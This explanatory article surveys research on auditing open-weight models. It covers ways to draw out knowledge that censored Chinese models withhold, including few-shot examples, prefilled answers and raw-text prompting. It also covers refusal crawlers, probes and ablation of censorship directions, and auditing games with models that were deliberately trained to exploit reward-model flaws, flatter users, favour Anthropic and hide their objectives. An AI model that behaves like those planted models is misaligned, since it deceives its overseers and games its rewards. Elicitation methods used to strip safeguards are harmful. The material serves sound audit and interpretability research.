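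The answer key is no more reliable than the two American models behind it. Most of the published examples are easy to check, such as the claim that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, settled in the United States. Others are closer to interpretation, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after an incident in the Hong Kong metro. A model could lose points on a claim like that because of a difference of opinion.

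The researchers tried several techniques, including these five:

- **An instruction to be honest**, placed in the model's standing instructions.
- **A started answer**, in which the tester turns the question into the opening of a statement and adds no new information.
- **No chat format**, in which the model continues a plain document. The document shows a "censored Chinese AI" dodging the question, says that a more objective AI would answer differently, and ends where that AI's answer should begin.
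- **Few-shot examples**, meaning 16 earlier questions on unrelated subjects, each with a correct answer that the same model had written.
- **Honesty fine-tuning** on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest and it replies truthfully. None of the conversations concerned the censored subjects.

The table gives the average honesty score for single answers and the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one claim in the key.

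| Technique | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a contradiction | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Started answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| No chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Few-shot examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
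| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Few-shot examples worked best on the larger model, and fine-tuning worked best on the smaller one. Dropping the chat format came second on both. An auditor who tries only one technique could therefore badly underestimate how much withheld information a model contains. None of the techniques brought either model close to GPT-4.1 mini, which had an advantage because the answer key came from its own answers.

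An auditor can also ask the same question repeatedly. The researchers pooled ten answers and counted a claim as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. By this measure, ordinary questions got Qwen3-32B to reveal 69 per cent of the claims, and few-shot examples raised that to 86 per cent. For the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share from 26 to 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Its pooled answers still contradicted 20 per cent of the claims, and an auditor without an answer key wouldn't know which ones.

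Some of the techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Few-shot examples helped even when they were random chat unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday requests and answers, also made the models more truthful, but fine-tuning on the same requests with answers written by a DeepSeek model did not. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have carried non-Chinese values. So the facts a fine-tuned model states are good evidence of what the original model had learned, but its tone and opinions may come from the new data.

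The two best techniques that need no retraining also worked on much larger models. Dropping the chat format raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, from 15.3 to 82.6, and few-shot examples raised it to 76.9. For Qwen3.5-397B, the score rose from 27.1 to 75.6 without the chat format and to 50.5 with few-shot examples. Withheld knowledge is therefore not necessarily harder to extract from more capable models. R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, which seems to have made the model more likely to answer the sensitive one.

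These techniques need different kinds of access. Anyone with a chat window can paste in few-shot examples. Writing the start of the model's answer requires a service that allows it. Rager and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic allowed this, while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. Dropping the chat format requires either a copy of the weights or a service that accepts raw text.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

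Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model can recognise its own false answers. They showed each model an answer it had given, presented it as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Qwen3-32B flagged 81 per cent of its untruthful answers and only 8 per cent of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, was 86 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 50 per cent for guessing. The smaller Qwen model scored 83 per cent, but it flagged 29 per cent of its truthful answers.

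Asking a model directly whether its last answer had contained inaccurate or biased statements worked less well. Qwen3-32B scored 75 per cent. The smaller model scored 34 per cent, worse than guessing, because it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An auditor should therefore present the answer to the model as someone else's.

The researchers also trained a probe on each model's activations, using identical statements that came after an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. None of the statements concerned Chinese politics. The probe scored 71 per cent on the larger model and 83 per cent on the smaller one.

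These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out answers that their measures couldn't clearly classify as truthful or untruthful. A model could also flag many of the untruthful answers by their official tone, without comparing them to facts it had withheld. Self-checking is still an easy way to decide which answers a person should look into first.

### Finding forbidden topics without a list

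All of these tests start with subjects that outsiders already suspect. Rager and colleagues developed a method that looks for refused topics without a list, modelled on the way a search engine's crawler follows links from page to page:

1. The program asks the model about "a sensitive topic" and starts its answer or reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and the program keeps the first ten items.
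2. It discards items that closely resemble ones it already has.
3. For each new item, the model writes six requests that a user might make about it, and the program puts those requests to the model in the ordinary way. If the model fails to write or answer at least half of them, the item counts as refused.
4. A refused item becomes the starting point for another round.

The researchers measured how much the crawler finds by testing it on Tulu 3 8B, a model whose forbidden topics they knew because its developers had published its safety training data. The data covers 36 topics, and the crawler found 30 of them with 1,000 prompts (the paper's abstract gives 31). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. Most of the topics that both methods missed were closer to kinds of request than to subjects, such as a user sharing a dream or asking the assistant for a recommendation.

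The crawler proved more useful on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Direct questions produced topics that most models refuse, such as weapons and fraud, but no politically sensitive ones. The crawler found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and censorship itself. The same search found no such political refusals in the Llama model it was built from, or in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. (It did find them in a compressed copy of Perplexity's retrained model.)

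Other researchers found almost no censorship in the same DeepSeek model. When Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 prompts, it censored 0.15 per cent of them. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the original R1. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise describes a distilled model that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs when the DeepSeek model it was distilled from denied the evidence. The difference may come from the prompts, since the crawler tests requests the model wrote itself about a topic it had just called forbidden. Running the crawler's requests and the 10,030 prompts on one copy of the model with the same settings would test this.

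The 83 per cent recovery rate also may not carry over to other models. Outsiders don't have a complete list of what DeepSeek's developers trained it to refuse, so they can't say what share the crawler found. The method looks only for refusals, so it would miss the slanted answers that Ozerov found in recent Chinese models.

### Recovered facts and recovered instructions

If Qwen names the charge on which Liu Xiaobo was convicted, a tester can check the answer against court records and news reports. A correct, specific answer that wasn't in the prompt is strong evidence that the model had learned the fact. Failing to recover a fact is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have used the wrong technique.

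Some researchers have used the same methods to recover what look like a model's instructions to itself, but these instructions are much harder to check. Rager and Bau wrote the start of R1's reasoning, saying that its fine-tuning had taught it not to discuss sensitive topics and that it must avoid the following points. R1 continued with a numbered list that included the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and Tibetan independence. The researchers called such lists highly suggestive, but cautioned that they did not yet understand how the lists were causally connected to the model's behaviour.

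Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, applied the method to Qwen3 in February 2026. He asked about China's international reputation and started the model's reasoning with a sentence about remembering "my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China". The model listed rules such as keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism, and it produced the same list on repeated runs. When Colville substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutral and objective language. He concluded that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 to deliver positive messages about China, but noted that the method was still being tested.

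The comparison between countries is good evidence that Qwen3 treats China differently, since the openings were otherwise the same. It is weaker evidence that the model contains these rules. The opening introduces a list of rules for the model to fill in, and a language model will normally continue a list that someone has started. Qwen3 even produced rules for Belgium, though Alibaba is unlikely to have trained it to follow any about that country. Getting the same list each time shows only that the list is a likely continuation. R1's list named particular topics in English but broad kinds of government misconduct in Chinese, which suggests that the model composed each list on the spot.

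A model could also write such a list from general knowledge. In a summary of their study, also titled *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the researchers report that models given the document about a "censored Chinese AI" often invented further examples. DeepSeek-R1 added exchanges about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xi Jinping, each with a censored and an unbiased answer. It had evidently learned which subjects China censors, as any model trained on enough news would.

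The most direct way to help tell a real rule from an invented one is to check whether the list predicts the model's ordinary behaviour. For this reason, the crawler sends the model separate requests before it counts a topic as refused. When Colville asked about human rights, one of the rules Qwen3 gave was to avoid direct references to Western countries. If the model really follows that rule, its ordinary answers about human rights in China should mention Western countries less often than its answers about Kenya do.

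Testers could also give the same opening to other models. If Llama, or a Qwen base model without post-training, produced much the same list about China, the list would probably reflect what people have written about Chinese AI. Testers could then reverse the opening so that it mentions a duty to criticise China. If Qwen3 wrote an equally fluent and stable list of rules for criticising China, the method would be producing whatever rules the tester implied.

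A list that passed all these tests would accurately describe the model's behaviour, but the model might not use anything like it when it answers. Post-training on thousands of example answers can produce a consistent slant without anyone writing the rule down. To find out what produces the slant, a tester has to change something inside the model and see whether the answers change.

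## Tracing a behaviour inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads those numbers and adds to their values. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most methods for reading activations assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in this space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further a point lies along that direction.

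To find out what produces a slanted answer, someone can look for such a direction, remove it and see whether the answer changes. Greg Frank, chief scientist at MACE AI, did this for political censorship in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026). He studied nine open-weight models from five labs. Eight of the models are Chinese and the other is Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and none has more than 9.4 billion parameters. His results are useful partly because several of them show how easily these methods can give misleading results.

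### Reading a concept from activations

Two common ways to find a direction both start with two sets of prompts. For the difference of means, a researcher averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose that in a model with only two dimensions, the activations average (7, 9) for politically sensitive prompts and (4, 5) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

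A probe multiplies each number in the same activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt by whether the total is above a threshold. Training chooses the weights that best separate the two groups of prompts, whereas the difference of means is the direction from the centre of one group to the centre of the other.

Frank wrote 24 prompts on six subjects that are sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each with a factual question about something else. He recorded the activations at the last token and trained a probe at each sampled layer. In all nine models, every probe sorted the prompts with 100 per cent accuracy.

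Probes on Qwen3-8B also scored 100 per cent at telling food from technology, and geography from music. Frank then shuffled the labels at random 200 times, so that "sensitive" and "harmless" meant nothing, and the probes still scored 100 per cent from the third layer onwards. The perfect score for telling sensitive prompts from harmless ones therefore does not prove that the models have something like a built-in censor's list.

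A researcher learns nothing from a probe that sorts its own training prompts perfectly, because with enough dimensions a probe can separate the prompts however they are grouped. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. This can fail with four points, but in three dimensions a flat plane can split four points into any two groups, provided they don't all lie in one plane. In the same way, 48 points generally need only 47 dimensions, and Qwen3-8B has 4,096.

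The informative test of a probe is on prompts left out of its training. Frank trained each probe on five of the six subjects and tested it on the sixth. In the eight models he tested this way, average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8 and 100 per cent. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The models seem to represent political sensitivity as something that Tibet and Tiananmen have in common.

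The figures are slightly inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy averaged about 79 per cent for GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, and 83 per cent for Phi-4-mini across a band of middle layers he had set in advance. Some of the held-out subjects also had only two test prompts.

Even a good probe result is weak evidence of censorship. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that Frank examined separately, also distinguished sensitive prompts from harmless ones, yet it never refused a political question in English. Detecting a sensitive subject is separate from what the model does next, which Frank calls "routing".

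*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard analysis of a brain scan appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. As a control, an outside auditor can use the configuration file that comes with an open-weight model to build a copy with random weights. If the method also appears to find political sensitivity in that copy, its finding on the real model is not evidence of anything the model learned.

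### Removing a direction

To learn whether the model uses a direction, a researcher removes it while the model is running. This is ablation. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a unit vector along the direction, the new activation is

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

The dot product *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts that multiple of *v* from *h*. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) from above and *h* = (10, 5), *h*·*v* = 6 + 4 = 10, so *h′* = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). The new activation has no component along *v*, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of *h* at right angles to *v* is unchanged. If the model stops refusing, the direction was contributing to the refusals.

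Frank's formula multiplies the subtracted part by a strength, α, which affects what his results mean. Ordinary ablation uses α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At α = 2, the activation in the example becomes (−2, −11). Its component along *v* is now −10, so the operation has reversed that component instead of removing it. At α = 8, the result is (−38, −59), which is about six times as long as the original activation and points largely in the opposite direction.

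In Frank's sweep, most refusals persisted at α = 2, all disappeared at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. Intervening at these strengths is closer to activation steering than to removing the direction. The results show that pushing hard against the political direction can stop Qwen3-8B refusing, but a test at α = 1 would be needed to show that the model's refusals normally depend on that direction.

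Frank ablated the political direction in four models and reports that three of them (GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) then gave accurate answers. Human graders rated 47 per cent of answers accurate before ablation and 53 per cent after, a difference of only two answers in a panel of 32 per condition. Partly factual answers rose from five to seven and evasive ones fell from six to four. No answer described the wrong event. So ablation did little harm to these models' knowledge, but they had already been answering about half the questions accurately.

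The models also refused few of the 48 prompts before ablation. GLM-4-9B refused five, Phi-4-mini three and the DeepSeek model two. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated all these refusals, and compares this with ablating a random direction and unrelated directions for sentiment and formality. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the sentiment direction at one layer raised refusals from three to seven, a larger change than eliminating all three.

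The evidence for Qwen3-8B is mixed. The model refused more often, and the control directions changed its refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, which strengthens the case. A direction drawn from the Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals on that subject from nearly 100 per cent to zero. But a direction drawn from eight subjects together lowered refusals across the larger prompt set by only about 4 points, from 23.6 per cent.

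Half of the eight Tiananmen test prompts had also helped Frank choose the strength, so he reran the experiment with separate prompts. He describes the new result as confirmation that ablation eliminates refusals, but Qwen3-8B had refused none of the new evaluation prompts before ablation, so there were no refusals to eliminate. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of the eight new prompts only after ablation.

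### When the model makes things up

With its political direction ablated, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing and usually made up an answer instead. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the party. Frank classed 72 per cent of 96 answers as confabulation. About 39 per cent of all answers named the wrong event, 20 per cent gave a wrong date and 14 per cent were off-topic filler. Another 19 per cent were garbled, and only 1 per cent were accurate.

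Frank's explanation is that this model stores facts and censorship along the same direction, so removing "this is about Tiananmen" also removes the knowledge that it happened in China in 1989. As support, he reports that when he ablated a direction for refusing harmful requests, none of the 48 answers named a wrong event.

This may be right, but the strength of the intervention could also explain the result. The formula moves an activation by α times its component along the chosen direction. Political prompts, by construction, have large components along the political direction, so the same α moves their activations much further along it than along another direction. An activation's component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about one sixty-fourth of its length, so using a random direction as a control changes the activation very little. To separate the two explanations,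 a researcher would have to move the activations equally far along an unrelated direction and see whether Waterloo appears again.

Fluent text that a model produces after an ablation isn't necessarily what it had been withholding. Auditors can get at the facts better with the elicitation techniques that Casademunt and colleagues tested, such as few-shot examples, and use ablation to find out what the model does with those facts.

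A direction also doesn't carry over from one model to another, so an outsider has to repeat the work for every new model. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from five to four out of 48, which is no more than noise. Two of the other models have activations of a different length, so the direction cannot be applied to them.

### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes a ranking of evidence for claims that a model "encodes" something, and asks researchers to state which level they have reached:

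1. **Separability on the training prompts.** A probe sorts the prompts it learned from. With few prompts and many dimensions, this always works.
2. **Generalisation to held-out categories.** A probe trained on some subjects recognises another. The model represents something the subjects share.
3. **Causal intervention.** Ablating the direction changes what the model does, so the direction is more than a bystander.
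4. **Failure analysis.** The way the model goes wrong under ablation indicates what else the direction carries.

The ranking is sound, and it also applies outside politics. In a preliminary test on gender stereotypes, Frank found a direction that separated stereotyped prompts from neutral ones, but ablating it did not change the model's behaviour. A researcher who had used only the probe might have concluded that they had found the model's bias.

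By his own standard, the evidence for a shared concept of political sensitivity comfortably reaches the second level. The case for the third level is plausible for Tiananmen refusals in Qwen3-8B but weak elsewhere. His failure analysis relies on that one model and on very strong interventions.

### Small samples and unreliable graders

Frank withdrew some of the most instructive results in the study. In a separate survey of 46 models, he measured how much more often each one censored questions about China than matched questions about the West, such as the Kent State shootings in place of Tiananmen. Moonshot's Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind, but 9 points with 32. The gap for a version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 points to −3, while the gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 (it had seemed to censor the Western questions more) to 74. With only eight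 prompts, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

Directions are just as unreliable. Frank tested whether models use the same mechanism to censor politics as to refuse harmful requests by measuring the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts, which suggested a shared mechanism, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs.

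For GLM-4-9B, the figure was 0.93 in the early layers when he defined the political direction with narrow questions, and 0.16 when he used broader, more provocative ones. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs of safety prompts for such comparisons. His political direction came from 24 pairs, so the GLM result is probably best treated as unsettled.

The headline claim about refusals also rests on a small sample. Within the Qwen family, Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 Chinese-language political prompts (25 per cent) and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none, while slant in the answers rose to the top of a five-point scale. If four refusals were distributed at random among 32 answers, 16 from each of two models, all four would come from the older one about 5 per cent of the time. The still older Qwen2.5-7B refused only once, so refusals did not decline steadily. Still, the pattern agrees with Ozerov's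 much larger survey of recent Chinese models.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the slant scores, and Frank's own check gives reason to doubt its finer judgements. Gemini labelled 43 of 96 ablated answers as politically evasive, but a human grader agreed about only 14 of them. Most of the rest were partly factual or simply vague. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same kind of mistake less often. The two model graders reported evasion at two to three times the human rate.

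No human has confirmed the Qwen3.5 models' perfect score of 5.00. People did read 128 Chinese-language answers from four other models and coded 94 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda, and a second reader largely agreed. The claim that Qwen models slant their answers in Chinese is therefore well supported, but it is much less certain that the slant has increased with each generation.

### From directions to parts

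A direction shows what information is present but not which part of the network puts it there or acts on it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for those parts in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. He focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

Frank's main technique was to swap a single attention head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one. If the swap makes the model treat the sensitive prompt more like the harmless one, the head was carrying something relevant. If the reverse swap makes the model treat the harmless prompt as sensitive, the head can also help trigger that response. Among ten candidates in Qwen3-8B, a head in layer 17 did best on the two tests combined. It attends to the politically loaded word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation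 in harmless ones. Frank calls it a "gate". When he switched it off, five of six later heads contributed less to refusing.

Researchers could easily have overlooked this head, because it adds almost nothing to the output directly and ranked 292nd by that measure. But swapping its activation had only a tiny effect, closing 1.1 per cent of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.3 per cent. Frank ran the swaps on only ten heads, so some of the other 1,142 may be better candidates.

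In the behavioural test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 prompts, both normally and with its gate head switched off. Intervening on 26 heads in several layers reduced refusals to 18. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the identified bands of heads changed one answer out of 30. An auditor can therefore have good statistical evidence that a component is involved in a behaviour, yet find that the model behaves the same without it. Networks often have several routes to the same output.

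Other researchers work with single neurons, the smallest units inside each layer. Edward Benson, a hobbyist programmer, used downloaded weights to build *These neurons control territorial claims*, an interactive map of the territorial claims made by Qwen3.5-4B. Visitors can turn any one of 14 neurons up or down and see which regions the model then calls disputed, independent or part of another country.

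The title overstates what the map can show. Benson picked the ten displayed prompts to make each neuron's influence visible. Also, a neuron that changes an answer when someone forces it far from its normal value may not produce that answer in ordinary use. Turning 14 randomly chosen neurons up and down by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

Opinion has begun to shift on studying single neurons, which many researchers had given up because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A standard automated description of when this neuron activates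 doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is another reason for caution about a map of single neurons.

### Labelling what is there

Probes and differences of means require the researcher to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. Researchers train it on a very large number of activations to find a long list of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, such that any activation is approximately the sum of a few of them:

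*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature, with nearly all the *f*s equal to zero. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor could compare the features that are active when Qwen answers a question about Taiwan with those for a question about Belgium, and ablate the ones that differ.

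The labels are guesses, though. A feature that activates on Taiwanese election reports might represent Taiwan, elections, newspaper style or something no reader would think of. Text that would test these guesses is hard to find, because a search can only return what is in its collection. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write the text instead. Given a direction from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the model writes examples that should activate it strongly, and it succeeded for 89 per cent of sparse-autoencoder features that it hadn't seen in training. Anyone with the weights can check an example by running it through Qwen and measuring the activation, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

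Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy learns to describe an activation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the activation's information.

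People may not read a description correctly even if it carries the right information, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding of the numbers and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. An outsider would have to make similar checks. A description such as "the user is asking about a subject I must avoid" is a good lead, but it is a language model's account of some numbers and has some of the same weaknesses as the lists of rules that Colville drew from Qwen3.

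### Tools and hardware

Outsiders don't have to build most of these tools themselves. Anthropic has released the training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained ones for popular open models. The Jacobian lens turns an activation at a middle layer into a list of words by estimating how the activation would affect the words the model eventually produces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The code and ready-made lenses for this version are public, and a demonstration for Qwen3.6-27B runs in a web browser.

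Sparse autoencoder coverage is uneven for newer models. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* offers one for a single layer of that model, and mentions another developer's autoencoder for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter version. According to its documentation, two standard software libraries for this kind of work did not yet support the Qwen3.5 architecture. A researcher who wants to study a different layer may have to train an autoencoder from scratch.

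Memory is the main hardware constraint. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-4B needs about 8 gigabytes, Qwen3-8B about 16 and Qwen3.6-27B about 54, plus some working space. A good gaming graphics card can hold either of the two smaller models. The largest needs a data-centre card or several consumer ones, and a natural language autoencoder needs room for at least one more model of the same size. The data for a probe, one layer's activations for Frank's 48 prompts, takes up less than half a megabyte, and an ordinary laptop can train the probe in seconds.

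Quantising a model saves memory but slightly changes its activations. An autoencoder or lens fitted to the original model may then give worse readings on the quantised copy, so an auditor should first check that the tool still works on it. Nearly all the published work on censorship directions concerns models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than the top-ranked models.

### Less ambition, more use

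For years, many researchers hoped to explain a network completely by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Such an explanation would in principle let someone identify every objective a model has. Two of the leading groups have since turned to narrower aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them.

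A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

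Researchers are relying more on activations partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If open-weight models go the same way, outsiders will have to depend more on activations too.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He believes that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata calls his larger claim a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about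 neurons, an auditor would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce a slant, and Frank's gate heads show that one well-understood part may matter little.

For now, outsiders can locate a behaviour they can already name. The editor whose newsletter model passes over Taiwanese elections could collect the model's activations for those stories and for similar stories about elections elsewhere, compute a direction that separates the two groups, test it on new stories, and ablate it to see whether the selection changes. One person with a decent graphics card could do this. But the stories have to be sorted into two groups first, and an editor who had never suspected anything about Taiwan would not have known to sort them that way.

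## Searching for a hidden objective without knowing what it is

The editor's method starts from a suspicion about Taiwan. An auditor with no suspicion has to search more widely, and it is hard to judge how well a search worked without knowing what there was to find. Researchers therefore practise with auditing games. One team trains a behaviour or objective into a model, a second team looks for it without knowing what it is, and the first team checks the answer. Researchers call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals.

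### Four teams and one planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* established the approach in 2025. Its researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 flaws and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit flaws it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. These behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had an objective rather than a collection of habits. The researchers also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour.

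Four teams then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded after they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws, which let them read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

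People who audit open-weight models usually lack the training data, as the fourth team did. But the result doesn't show how much the data helped, because there were only four teams and their access to the model also differed. Anthropic also cautions that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains the model's flaws.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features, which led it to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text about worrying AI behaviour found the same documents just as well. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor had only a strange answer, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the data for that recipe finds other recipes. But the features that were active while the model wrote it included some about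 reward-model flaws, and switching those on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate, and people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to audit 56 models. Each is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the subject or the user, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, being sceptical about AI regulation when a specific law comes up, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

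The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way, and this was enough to make the model show the behaviour.

In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models initially admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and transcript-trained models on about 9 per cent. The researchers therefore trained the models not to admit it, using a weaker and a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training.

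The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model being tested and add to that model's standing instructions, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. They later found a bug in the training data for the stronger secrecy method, so they retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, and the results below are the corrected ones.

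| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text without the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Started answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

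Dropping the chat format and writing the start of the model's answer are two of the three best tools, and both are elicitation techniques that also worked on censored Qwen models. With the third, the auditor supplies the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes the user's message. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The helper model makes these tools more productive by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collecting the results.

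When the agent had the model simulate user messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, which revealed that it favours Anthropic's researchers. The agent identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

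Sheshadri and colleagues class these as black-box tools because they use only text. An ordinary chat app doesn't provide them, but anyone with the weights can use all three. In this test, the main benefit of having the weights was control over the text the model continues, rather than access to its activations.

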